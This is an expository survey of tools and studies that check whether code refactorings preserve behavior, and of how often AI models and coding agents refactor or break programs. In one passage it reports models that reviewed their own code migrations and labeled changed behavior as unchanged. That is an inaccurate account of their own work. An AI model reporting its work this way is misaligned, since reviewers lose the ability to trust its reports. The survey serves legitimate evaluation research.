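Their labels also test RefactoringMiner. The labeling page had already marked 23,682 lines as refactoring, using version 1.0 of the detector, and the instructions were not to trust these marks. For 21.6% of the marked lines, at least three people agreed that the line was part of the bug fix. Some of these errors occurred where a programmer had changed what the program did by reordering code or moving an expression into a variable.

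Only 5,297 lines in the collection have "refactoring" as their agreed label, so at most 22% of the marked lines can have that label. Many of the other marked lines were probably in test files, which people often labeled entirely as tests. Version 1.0 is old, and later versions may make fewer such errors.

Herbold and colleagues also reviewed earlier counts of tangled commits, which vary widely. Herzig and Zeller estimated that at least 15% of bug-fixing commits were tangled, but could not decide about 2,498 of the 3,047 they examined. Nguyen and colleagues found 22%. Other studies counted changes to single files. Kochhar and colleagues found that 28% of these changes did not contribute to the fix, while Mills and colleagues found 50%. Herbold and colleagues could reproduce several of these figures by adopting the earlier definitions of tangling, so much of the variation comes from differences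 in what the studies counted.

Their review cites Kawrykow and Robillard (2011), who found that at most 15.5% of all commits leave the logic of the source code unchanged. This count is close to the share that matters for equivalence checking, and it is well below the 41% of commits that contain some refactoring.

### PurityChecker

RefactoringMiner's developers have tried to close this gap with PurityChecker, an extension that checks whether a refactoring detected by RefactoringMiner is pure. According to Xu and colleagues, it traces whether each original statement was moved, changed or replaced, then compares these changes with a set of rules about what the refactoring may involve. If the rules account for every difference, the refactoring is pure. For example, when a programmer extracts a method, a variable may need a new name inside it, and that difference can be part of the refactoring,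 but a new tax rate cannot.

Xu and colleagues report a precision of 95% and a recall of 88% for PurityChecker. They used it to collect 1,099 pure refactorings from 18 Java projects as exercises for testing AI models. They kept only six types of refactoring, all of which extract, move or inline methods (inlining replaces a call to a method with the method's statements), and discarded any that failed to compile or failed the project's tests. They read 200 of the remaining refactorings and found that all were pure. The method seems reliable within this narrow scope and with tests as a second filter.

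It did much worse on Ayub and colleagues' 183 commits. PurityChecker handles only nine types of refactoring, and it gave no result for 119 of the commits, or 65%. Ayub and colleagues say that it was highly accurate on the rest, but their own percentages point the other way. They imply the following split for the 64 commits on which it did give a result:

| PurityChecker's result | Behavior changed | Behavior preserved |
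|---|---|---|
| Not pure | 32 | 16 |
| Pure | 10 | 6 |

PurityChecker was right about 38 of the 64 commits. The ten in the lower left are the serious errors, because a reviewer who skipped all 16 commits it called pure would have missed ten that changed behavior.

The two evaluations' results probably differ so much because Xu and colleagues assessed single refactorings, while Ayub and colleagues assessed whole commits. A commit can contain a pure Extract Method in one file and a new feature in another. Ayub and colleagues' strict rule about added functionality may also contribute to the difference. And PurityChecker analyzes code without running it, so it can miss a change like the one in getTokenList().

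### Equivalent code that detectors cannot explain

The errors so far come from treating a commit as behavior-preserving when it isn't. Someya and colleagues measured the opposite problem, behavior-preserving edits that RefactoringMiner doesn't detect. They took 100 pairs of Java methods from a collection where both methods in a pair return the same output for any given input. Since the paired methods are equivalent, a perfect detector could break down every difference between them into a series of behavior-preserving steps.

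They ran RefactoringMiner on each pair, applied the refactorings it found to the first method and measured how much closer this brought it to the second. Call the original methods Left and Right, and the partly converted one Mid. Then

share explained = 1 − (difference between Mid and Right) / (difference between Left and Right),

where the difference is the number of tokens (names, symbols and other small units of code) that someone would have to add or delete. If Left and Right differ by 50 tokens and Mid and Right by 40, the refactorings have explained 20%.

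A single run of RefactoringMiner explained an average of 20.0% of the difference in each pair. It found nothing the researchers could apply in 58 of the 100 pairs, and it explained the whole difference in only two. One reason was that different method or parameter names could prevent it from matching the methods at all.

The researchers therefore made these names the same by hand and ran RefactoringMiner repeatedly, applying the refactorings it found each time. This raised the average to 33.9%, but still only two pairs were fully explained.

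Then one of the researchers studied the remaining differences and wrote down 67 more operations that preserve behavior. Most are changes any programmer would know, such as swapping the two branches of a condition and reversing the test, removing a double negation, or replacing one kind of loop with another. With these, the average share of differences explained rose to 77.5%, and 53 pairs were fully explained.

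Neither the 20.0% nor the 77.5% is a reliable forecast for real commits. The methods in a pair need not be two versions of the same code and can differ far more than a method does before and after a typical commit, so RefactoringMiner may well do better on ordinary changes. The 77.5% is probably too high, because the researcher derived the 67 operations from the same 100 pairs. One person also found and applied them by hand, and some preserve behavior only under certain conditions. Nineteen involve Java's libraries, such as replacing the text-building class StringBuffer with StringBuilder. Both give the same results in simple use, but only StringBuffer is safe when several parts of a program use it at the same time.

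The 41.3% includes many commits that change behavior and leaves out some that preserve it. For example, the detector counts the commit that moved the tax calculation and raised the rate. Swapping the branches of a condition and reversing its test preserves behavior, but a detector without a rule for that operation won't count a commit that does only this. Even if the detector named refactorings more accurately, it would still count commits that also change behavior. To find out whether a particular commit preserved behavior, researchers usually have to run both versions.

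## Testing whether a change preserved behavior

Differential testing means running the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. In the shop example, a tester could give both versions of checkout a basket worth $100. If the programmer only moved the tax calculation into addTax, both receipts show $120. If the programmer also raised the tax rate, the new receipt shows $125, so the tester knows the behavior changed.

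Running the old and new code on the same input can prove that a change altered behavior, but not that it preserved behavior, because the two versions may still give different results on the next input. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of how AI systems use tests.

### Why a project's own tests are not enough

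A project's existing tests often can't be run on both versions to compare their behavior, because tests call code by name. If a commit renames getTokenList() to getTokens(), a test that uses either name will compile with only one of the versions. Programmers usually update the tests in the same commit, but then each version has its own tests, and somebody has to confirm that both sets check for the same behavior.

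Even tests that run on both versions may never reach the changed code. Rachatasumrit and Kim, cited by Gheyi and colleagues, found that many developers' tests don't adequately exercise the code that refactorings affect. The problem is especially common in libraries, because much of their code exists for outside programs to call. In about half of the cases that Ayub and colleagues studied, nothing in the project called the code that the commit had changed. Tools that generate tests can help, but in an experiment by Silva, Alves and Andrade, cited by Ayub and colleagues, they caught fewer than half of the refactoring mistakes.

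### How SemaDiff works

Ayub and colleagues designed SemaDiff to get around both problems. It tests the changed code indirectly, through other code that is the same in both versions. It works in three steps:

1. **Find unchanged callers.** SemaDiff reads the diff, works out which classes call the changed code, and keeps those that the commit left alone.
2. **Generate a new caller.** GPT-5 writes a small class that calls the changed code through public methods and compiles with both versions. If the class doesn't compile, SemaDiff asks for another.
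3. **Generate tests and run them.** GPT-5 receives the diff and the callers, and writes tests that should come out differently if the behavior changed. SemaDiff runs the tests on both versions. If any test gives a different result, it classifies the commit as behavior-changing, and otherwise as behavior-preserving.

One commit in the paper renames a private method from defensiveCopy to clone. The method copies a list of settings so that outside code can't alter the program's own list. An ordinary test can't call a private method, but the public method getConfigurations uses it in both versions. GPT-5 wrote a class that passes some settings to the program, alters the original list and then reads the program's first setting. If the renamed method had stopped making copies, a test of this class could reveal it.

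A generated caller can also be much easier to test than a real one. The commit that introduced the name DIRECTION_MARKER_RECEIVE changed a method whose real caller downloads email. To reach the method through that caller, a test needs a real or simulated mail server, a login, a chosen folder and replies in the right order. The generated class calls the method directly. Tests of generated callers exposed over 98% of the behavior changes that SemaDiff found, while tests of existing callers exposed about 15%.

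Comparing two versions also makes up for a weakness of tests written by AI models, which often expect the wrong result. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, took a program that counts distinct strings and changed it to ignore the last one. They asked GPT-5.2 to write tests for the changed program without showing it the original. One test supplied ten different strings and expected the answer 10, although the program now printed 9. Across eight models, 23,977 of 119,163 tests for programs changed in this way failed, and over 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program. Such a test looks like evidence of a bug when it is run only on the new program, but running it on both versions correctly shows that they differ.

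### What "no difference found" is worth

Ayub and colleagues tried SemaDiff on their 183 hand-labeled Java commits, of which 95 changed behavior and 88 preserved it. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two numbers, but its table and results agree on 95 and 88.) SemaDiff classified about 76% of the commits correctly. Its precision for behavior-changing commits was 100% and its recall about 59%. Those percentages imply these counts:

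| SemaDiff's result | Behavior changed | Behavior preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Difference found | 53 | 0 |
| No difference found | 37 | 86 |
| Failed to run | 5 | 2 |

All 53 differences that SemaDiff reported were real. But it found no difference in 123 commits, and 37 of those, or 30%, had changed behavior. Across the whole collection, 52% of commits changed behavior, so finding no difference lowered the chance of a change only to 30%.

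Part of the problem is that each test must compile with both versions, so it can't directly call a method that is public only in the new one. The team's strict rule still counts such additions as behavior changes, including the 15 that the team debated. Even if SemaDiff missed all 15 and a more lenient rule counted them as behavior-preserving, 22 of the 123 clean results would still be wrong.

The instructions for writing tests may have caused other misses. They require GPT-5 to generate only passing tests when a commit is a pure refactoring. If GPT-5 mistakes a behavior change for a pure refactoring, it may write tests that fit its mistake instead of tests that could expose it.

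How far to trust a clean result also depends on how common behavior changes are among the commits being tested. Let p be the share that change behavior and r the tool's recall. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the chance that a commit with a clean result changed behavior is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

For the commits on which SemaDiff ran, p was 51% and r was 59%, which gives the 30% above. With the same recall, the chance would be about 4% if one commit in ten changed behavior, and 62% if eight in ten did. Ayub and colleagues deliberately sought hard cases, so a reviewer can't use their sample to choose a value for p. Recall may also differ in other projects.

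The 100% precision is more likely to carry over, because each reported difference comes with a test that anyone can rerun. Precision also stayed at 100% when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with weaker models or with Randoop, an older rule-based test generator. But 53 cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, and a test that depends on the time or on random numbers could give different results between runs for reasons unrelated to the commit.

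### Bugs from people and from refactoring tools

There is little good evidence on how often people break programs by refactoring. The shortened getTokenList() method is one case, reported in Apache's issue tracker. The rise in bug fixes that Kim and colleagues saw after refactorings is only indirect evidence, and the 95 behavior-changing commits in SemaDiff's collection include many changes that programmers intended. Ayub and colleagues cite a claim that around 90% of manual refactorings are "prone to errors", but they don't explain what that means, so the figure is a poor guide to how many introduce bugs.

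Automated refactoring tools have a better-documented record. A tool should check certain conditions before editing code, such as whether a new name is already in use. Programming languages have so many interacting rules that tool makers miss some of these conditions.

Gheyi and colleagues describe an Eclipse refactoring that changed a program's behavior. In Java, a class can extend another and inherit its methods, and "super" refers to the class above. In their program, class C extends B, and B extends A. The method k returns 10 in A and 20 in B. Another method in B, m, calls super.k() and gets 10 from A. Eclipse moved m down into C, where "super" refers to B, so the new version compiled but printed 20 instead of 10. Gheyi and colleagues also cite Gligoric and colleagues, who found 77 refactoring-related bugs in Eclipse by studying five large open-source projects.

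In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) examined 217 refactorings of TextBlob, a text-processing library, that the Python refactoring tool Rope had completed without any apparent problem. An experienced Python developer read the diffs and judged that 64 of the refactorings had changed behavior.

In one of these, TextBlob had a list class, WordList, whose extend method converted each added string into a Word object. Rope removed the method as part of an Inline Method refactoring. The program still ran because WordList inherits another extend method from Python's ordinary list. But that method adds strings without converting them, so later code that expected Word objects could behave incorrectly.

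The 64 cases came from 13 distinct bugs, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of the 13 reports. The rate of 64 in 217 is a poor estimate of how often Rope fails in daily use, because Inline Method accounts for 52 of the 64 cases and the experiment included refactorings that few programmers would choose, such as renaming the special method Python uses to create objects. Oliveira and colleagues also tried the reported examples in PyCharm, PyDev and VS Code, where those tools supported the refactoring, and saw no similar problems.

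### Models that read the change without running it

A language model can also judge a change just by reading it. Ayub and colleagues gave GPT-5 the diffs of the same 183 commits and asked whether each preserved behavior. It was right about 86.9% of them. It flagged 103 commits as behavior-changing, 16 of them wrongly (84.5% precision), and judged that the other 80 preserved behavior, though 8 of those had changed it (91.6% recall).

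A commit that GPT-5 judged to preserve behavior by reading it had a 10% chance of being a behavior change, compared with 30% for one that SemaDiff judged by running tests. Ayub and colleagues prefer SemaDiff because it raised no false alarms. But missed changes matter more to a reviewer deciding what to skip, and GPT-5 did much better on that measure. GPT-5 may have had an easier task, because a newly public method is easy to see in a diff but hard to reach with a test that must compile on both versions.

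The two methods also work together. Gheyi and colleagues asked models to spot faulty refactorings and, for each claimed behavior change, to write a test that gave different results on the two versions. The model got credit only if its test did so. Their collection contains 226 bugs from refactoring tools, but 185 are compilation errors, which a compiler finds without AI. Of the 41 behavior changes, GPT-5.4 caught 38 on its first attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 40.

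GPT-5.4 raised two false alarms on 50 correct refactorings. Both came from tests that used reflection, a Java feature that lets code inspect and access parts of a program that are normally private. The tests exposed differences that the researchers' chosen observer was supposed to ignore.

These results are good, but they come from programs of 3 to 28 lines. The bug reports are public and some date from 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.4 caught 92.7% of behavior changes, but only 58.5% when the researchers turned off the randomness in how it chose its words.

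The models had more trouble with diffs from real projects. Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the diffs of 44 refactorings and allowed it to answer "unknown", which it did for 18. In many of these, the answer depended on callers or related classes that the diff didn't show. The model classified 24 as preserving behavior, and the researchers agreed that the visible code supported those judgments, although they had no independent check of the whole projects. It flagged the other two as behavior changes, but the researchers could not confirm either one.

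GPT-5.2 was much stricter when Oliveira and colleagues gave it the 217 Rope refactorings. It flagged all 64 that the developer considered behavior changes, but also 133 of the 153 that the developer had judged safe. In one of those 133, Rope had moved a step into a new method, and GPT-5.2 flagged it because another class might later replace that method with its own version. That is possible in Python, but many routine refactorings would fail by this standard. The developer agreed that the 20 refactorings GPT-5.2 cleared were safe, but a reviewer who relied on it would still have to read the other 197.

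The developer's judgments are also limited, because they covered only what the diff showed. The developer approved the removal of a public method, upper(), because no caller was visible. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, flagged that code using the method would break or behave differently, which is correct for any such caller. Some disagreements therefore come from the choice of observer, and better models won't remove those unless someone specifies which observer to use.

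### Refactorings written by AI models

The same testing methods can measure how often AI models change a program's behavior when asked to refactor it. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, February 2026) tests such refactorings with differential fuzzing. Fuzzing automatically generates many varied inputs, and differential fuzzing compares two programs on those inputs.

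Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to refactor 364 short Python programs and functions from three standard collections of coding problems, once to make each one faster and once to make it simpler. They told each model to return the original code if it couldn't make a safe change. This gave 4,368 refactorings. After removing those that timed out or failed to compile, they ran the remaining 3,538 against the originals, with 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each full program. They counted a refactoring as not equivalent if there was a single mismatch.

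| Model | Refactorings that were not equivalent |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 22.0% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| Codestral | 35.1% |

Of the 933 refactorings that changed behavior, 202 (about 22%) passed all the tests that came with the coding problems. More tests didn't necessarily help. One collection averaged 21 tests per problem and another averaged three, yet both missed about 22% of the faulty refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests check similar paths through the program. The true failure rates are probably higher than the table shows, because fuzzing can also miss differences and the researchers left out code that didn't compile.

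The missed cases are a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on tests alone. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) had GPT-4o mini refactor 100 Python classes and concluded from the classes' tests that the model generally preserved behavior. Xu and colleagues also treated passing tests as confirmation of equivalence, but only alongside PurityChecker's results.

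GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several of the other models were small or already old when Dristi and Dwyer tested them, so the percentages are best read as historical results. Because studies of newer models measure somewhat different things, they don't directly show how far the rate has fallen from GPT-4o's 18.6%.

*Articulate but Wrong*, a 2026 paper, comes closest. It tested 11 production models on updating code from Python 2 to Python 3, which treat some identical code differently. For example, 7 / 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. The models changed the behavior of 39.7% of the snippets that contained such code, and of 7.0% of ordinary snippets. The comparison checked number types, so a result of 2.0 instead of 2 counted as a change, even though Python's usual equality test treats the two as equal.

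The models then reviewed their own work and missed 31.7% of the changes they had introduced. The miss rate ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Some models correctly described the difference between the two Python versions but still labeled the behavior unchanged. More capable and more expensive models didn't consistently make fewer mistakes. The 39.7% applies to code chosen to be difficult, so the 7.0% is a better, though still rough, guide to simpler updates.

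*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 70 refactoring tasks from larger open-source projects. Each model passed the tests 60% to 80% of the time. The tests also check whether the new code has the structure the task asked for, so an agent can preserve behavior and still fail because it didn't finish the refactoring. The 20% to 40% failure rate is therefore not a rate of behavior change. Full marks also required clean, complete work, and the best result was 48.6%, by Claude Opus 4.7.

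*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tested newer models on 450 Java files from 15 projects. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every file through a workflow that planned the refactoring and checked the result. The researchers then compared the text of each file before and after, without running the programs, to look for warning signs such as missing public methods or altered error handling. Between 82% and 90% of the rewritten files passed the combined check.

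Passing that check is weak evidence, since the shortened getTokenList() would probably pass it too. Failing the check on public methods is more informative, because an outside program that calls a removed method will usually break. Between 6% and 14% of the files failed it, depending on the model. When Waseem and colleagues simply asked the same models to refactor, without the workflow, about 25% of the files in a smaller sample failed that check. The models saw one file at a time, without the rest of the project or its tests, so an agent that can search for callers, compile the code and run the tests should avoid many of these errors.

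## What AI coding agents change

In open-source projects, coding agents mostly add features and fix bugs. About 7% of their pull requests count as refactorings when researchers label each one with a single purpose, and up to 25% do when researchers allow several. There is much less evidence from private code.

### What agents submit to popular projects

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened by August 1, 2025. The agents are OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies their work by special accounts, labels that the agents' platforms attach, and authorship details in commits.

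The dataset also gives a purpose for 33,596 of these pull requests, which come from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a like). A GPT model gave each pull request one label, based on the Conventional Commits categories. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026), the model worked from the titles. The shares below are calculated from the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026).

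| Label | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| feat | 14,450 | 43.0% |
| fix | 8,106 | 24.1% |
| docs | 3,887 | 11.6% |
| test | 2,356 | 7.0% |
| refactor | 2,288 | 6.8% |
| chore | 896 | 2.7% |
| build | 627 | 1.9% |
| ci | 411 | 1.2% |
| perf | 340 | 1.0% |
| style | 188 | 0.6% |
| other | 31 | 0.1% |
| revert | 16 | 0.05% |

If the labels are accurate, about 67% of these pull requests change behavior, 28% preserve it, and nearly all of the remaining 5% (build and chore) could do either. On the same assumption, the shares for commits that developers labeled themselves were 47%, 25% and 28%. Pull requests labeled refactor, perf or style, where comparing behavior could save the most reading, make up 8.4% of the agents' total.

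The counts include rejected pull requests, but excluding them changes the share of refactorings little. Multiplying each count by the acceptance rate that Rahman and colleagues report for that agent and label puts refactorings at about 6.7% of accepted pull requests.

Errors in the docs and test labels could matter more. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) sorted pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files that describe the servers and networks a program needs. In a check of 20 pull requests classified as documentation and 20 as tests, only 7 of each were classified correctly. The rest often added a new feature along with the documentation or tests. If AIDev's docs and test labels were equally unreliable, and every mislabeled pull request changed behavior, the 28% would fall to about 16%. That is a pessimistic guess from two small samples of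 unusual code, but a label chosen from a pull request's title could easily leave out a new feature.

The totals also mostly reflect one agent, Codex, which opened 65% of the 33,596 pull requests and 86% of those labeled "test". The share labeled "refactor" varies less across agents, from 5.7% for Claude Code to 9.1% for Devin.

### Agents compared with people

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared AIDev's agent pull requests with 6,618 by people, using the same labels. Among closed pull requests, new features made up 42.8% of the agents' work and 28.5% of the people's. The shares for bug fixes were closer, at 23.6% and 27.2%. After features and fixes, agents most often submitted documentation (12.0%) and tests (7.2%), while people most often submitted chores (13.3%) and build changes (9.6%).

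Agents and people differ little in how much they refactor. Khosravani and Mockus classify 8.4% of agents' pull requests and 7.8% of people's as "perfective". The 8.4% matches the combined share of refactor, perf and style in the table above, so the term probably covers those three labels. By this count, agents submit more features and fewer chores than people do, but about the same proportion of the changes where an equivalence check would be most useful.

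The human and agent pull requests probably come from somewhat different projects. The human ones appear to be the comparison set from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which used projects with at least 500 stars, while the cutoff for the agent pull requests was 100. Less popular projects may be younger and need more new features, whether people or agents write them.

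*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) found a different ranking, with documentation, managing outside libraries and testing as agents' most frequent tasks. The comparison covers 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects, including 9,428 by agents up to November 2025.

The researchers did not use AIDev's labels because they were designed for people's commits. Instead, they had a model summarize each agent pull request, used software to group similar summaries, and named the resulting 24 topics by hand. In a check of 100 pull requests, 87 fit their assigned topic.

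Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers mainly use agents for simple, repetitive tasks, but their ranking of topics is weak evidence for this. New features are split across many topics, such as user interfaces, cloud services and connections to language models, while nearly all documentation falls under one. Documentation could therefore be the largest topic even in a project where agents spend most of their time on features.

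The researchers also compared 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as the people's, or less likely, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

### Why some studies find more refactoring

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found refactoring in 24.9% of Claude Code's pull requests and 14.9% of people's. They searched GitHub for pull requests from February 24 to April 30, 2025 that contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". They matched these with pull requests that the same developers had made in the same projects without the agent, going back as far as April 2024 to find enough matches. This is a better comparison than one between different developers.

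The researchers read 213 of the agent's accepted pull requests and 221 of the people's, and labeled each with all of its purposes. They found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the agent's and 12.2% of the people's. The most common combinations were tests with a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix.

Part of the gap between Claude Code and developers working on their own exists because Claude Code put more kinds of work into each pull request, so each one got more labels. According to the published percentages, the agent's pull requests had an average of 1.57 labels and the developers' had 1.16. Claude Code also did somewhat more refactoring, which accounts for about 16% of all the labels on its pull requests and 13% on the developers'.

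They also explain much of the disagreement with AIDev, as the results for Claude Code alone suggest. *Agentic Much?* sampled the 790 commits in the table.

| Claude Code's work | Labeling method | Share with refactoring |
|---|---|---|
| 459 pull requests in AIDev | One label each, from a model that worked from the title | 5.7% |
| 790 commits | One label each, from the commit message or by hand | 9.9% |
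| 213 accepted pull requests | As many labels as needed, by hand | 24.9% |

The three groups cover different projects and periods, so labeling may not explain the whole range. But a single label will miss refactorings done alongside other work.

The 24.9% overstates how many pull requests an equivalence check could approve as a whole. A refactoring that comes with new tests can pass such a check, but one that comes with a bug fix should fail. Even a pull request meant only as refactoring may not preserve behavior. In one, Claude Code replaced the library a program used to read XML, a text format for storing data. Watanabe and colleagues say the program's external behavior stayed the same, since all the tests passed with unchanged output. They also say the new library improved error handling, which a calling program might notice if it gave it a damaged file.

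### Refactorings in agents' Java commits

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for refactorings in the code itself. They ran RefactoringMiner on 14,998 Java commits from AIDev's pull requests, after removing tutorials, coursework and other toy projects. The tool found at least one refactoring in 5,789 commits, or 38.6%. This is close to the 41.3% that Niu and colleagues found in their 21 Java projects.

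In 3,907 commits, or 26.1% of the total, the message also counted as stating an intention to refactor, but the test for intention was very loose. The researchers used an established list of 87 patterns that includes any word beginning with "add", "fix", "chang" or "remov". A commit with the message "Fix crash on empty basket" therefore counts as intentional refactoring if the agent also renamed a variable. When the researchers later analyzed why agents refactor, they left out commits that a model had classified as bug fixes.

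The other 11,091 commits contained 36.6% of the individual refactorings. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agents refactor much more heavily when they say they intend to. However, 9,209 of the 11,091 commits contained no refactoring, which lowers the group's average. The remaining 1,882 had about ten refactorings each, compared with about eight in the commits that stated an intention. A few very large commits may have raised either average, but a reviewer can't rely on the commit message to find the refactorings.

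The agents' refactorings were similar in kind to those people made in earlier research. Changes entirely within a method made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings and 24.4% of the people's. Variable renames were a larger share of the agents' refactorings, at 7.6% compared with 3.3%. This helps automatic checking, since a tool can usually confirm that renaming a variable inside a method doesn't change behavior. Codex made 89.3% of the commits, so the results may not hold for other agents.

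### Pull requests and direct commits

Agents' work may also look different depending on where researchers search. In June 2026, Khosravani and Mockus published a census of agents in more than 180 million repositories, which store projects' code and history. They searched for agents' names and signatures in commits and for the configuration files that some agents use, then compared the results with AIDev's pull requests.

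AIDev and the census show almost opposite proportions of Codex and Claude Code. AIDev contains 814,522 pull requests by Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code. The census found 843 commits by Codex and 850,157 by Claude Code up to late 2025. Codex usually works on remote computers and submits pull requests. Projects often squash these, combining all the commits into one, which removes the agent's signature. Claude Code usually signs the commits it makes directly. In the period that AIDev covers, a count of pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show that they used Claude Code.

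Features also make up a larger share of agents' pull requests than of people's. Agents that commit directly seem to do more bug fixing than people in the same projects. For example, 55.4% of Claude Code's commit messages contained words associated with bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of people's.

These differences could come from differences between the agents, so Khosravani and Mockus looked at Devin, which appears often in both sources. Features made up 45% of its labeled pull requests and 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% and 46%. They conclude that the mix of work depends mainly on how people deploy an agent, and much less on which agent they use.

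AIDev's counts offer some support. Fixes make up 40% of Copilot's pull requests but 20% of Codex's. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* explains that maintainers give Copilot its tasks by assigning it reported issues. Many of those issues presumably describe bugs.

The Devin result is less convincing than it looks, because a pull request and a commit are different units. Suppose Devin adds gift cards to the shop's program. Its first commit adds the feature, and two more fix problems it finds along the way. Researchers would record one feature if they counted pull requests, but one feature and two fixes if they counted commits. Pull requests in AIDev's popular projects average 2.6 commits, so this could account for some of the reversal even if people gave Devin the same work. The commits also date from December 2025 to April 2026, after AIDev's coverage ends, and Khosravani and Mockus acknowledge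 that they did not match the projects.

The sample in *Agentic Much?* also complicates the idea that direct commits are mainly repairs. Of its 790 Claude Code commits, 35.7% added features and 29.9% fixed bugs. Among the human commits that Zeng and colleagues collected, only 17% added features. *Agentic Much?* suggests that agents are most common in young projects, which need features more than upkeep, and that ordinary bots already handle many chores.

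The census is still a good reason to distrust any single figure for what agents do. But the studies that allow only one label per change agree fairly well on refactoring, which makes up 6.8% of pull requests in AIDev and 9.9% of commits in the Claude Code sample.

### Newer public data

Agents now produce far more code than AIDev's labeled subset covers. *Testing with Coding Agents* (October 2026) identified agent support in 115,771 of 336,041 accepted pull requests in Java alone. It studies testing, so it doesn't give a newer count of refactorings.

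*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, the October study of infrastructure code, compares types of change. It found no robust differences between people and "silent" agents, but disclosed agents created new infrastructure more often. This suggests that the agents whose work is easiest to identify may not be typical.

The meaning of the labels is also less clear in some newer projects. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 77,773 commits to plugins that give Claude Code new abilities. Features made up 39.6% of the commits, compared with 17.2% in conventional open-source projects. Claude helped write 34.9% of the plugin commits.

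A plugin consists largely of instructions in ordinary English, which Claude reads as it works. Changing a sentence in one of these files can change what the agent does, even though the files look like documentation. Hereiz and colleagues found that the labels docs, perf, style and refactor all had substantially different meanings in these projects. So we can't assume that documentation changes preserve behavior here. Differential testing is also harder, because a language model can respond differently to the same instructions from one run to the next.

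### Company data on private code

Anthropic has published two analyses of Claude Code use that don't depend on public repositories. The larger one, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and chose the activity that best described its aim:

| Activity | Share of sessions |
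|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software, such as installing or monitoring it | 17% |
| Planning or exploring existing code | 14% |
| Analyzing data or writing prose | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

These figures have no separate category for refactoring, so they can't show how often people ask for a behavior-preserving change. They count sessions, and a session can produce many commits or none. They also leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity.

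Over the seven months, fixing fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing together roughly doubled, to about 20%. If the mix of agents' work in public projects changed as fast, AIDev's shares from mid-2025 could already be well out of date.

The other analysis, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), examined 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from the company's own staff, drawn from February and August 2025. New features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of the transcripts, and design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. In August, 8.6% of tasks were "papercut fixes", small improvements that people had previously put off. These include refactoring code to make it easier to maintain, but also building charts and keyboard shortcuts for the terminal, which add behavior, so the 8.6% does not measure refactoring alone.

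The amount of refactoring can also grow even if its share does not. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at the company, respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Some said in interviews that they now cleaned up badly structured code they would once have left alone. They also preferred to give Claude tasks whose results they could easily verify. A dependable equivalence check would make refactoring easy to verify, so people might ask agents to do more of it.

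Both analyses come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Its employees are unusually experienced users of the tool, and the company says the findings about them probably don't generalize to other organizations.

### What open-source data cannot show

Public repositories don't show how much of the "human" work came from agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) explains that developers open Claude Code and Codex pull requests, and most Cursor ones, under their own accounts. It therefore counts a pull request as human only if no sign of an agent was detected. But developers can switch off the signatures agents leave, or commit agent-written code themselves. That work is then counted as human, which makes agents and people look more alike than they are.

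Relying on signatures can also overstate how much of the work agents did. A signature shows that an agent took part, but the developer may have written or rewritten much of the commit. When a project squashes a pull request, one signed commit can make the whole pull request look like the agent's work.

AIDev is also not a random sample of software projects. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out that a project enters the dataset only if a recognized agent was involved in at least one of its pull requests. Projects that ban agents, or whose developers hide their use, are missing. The labeled subset also leaves out projects with 100 stars or fewer, which probably include many small personal projects.

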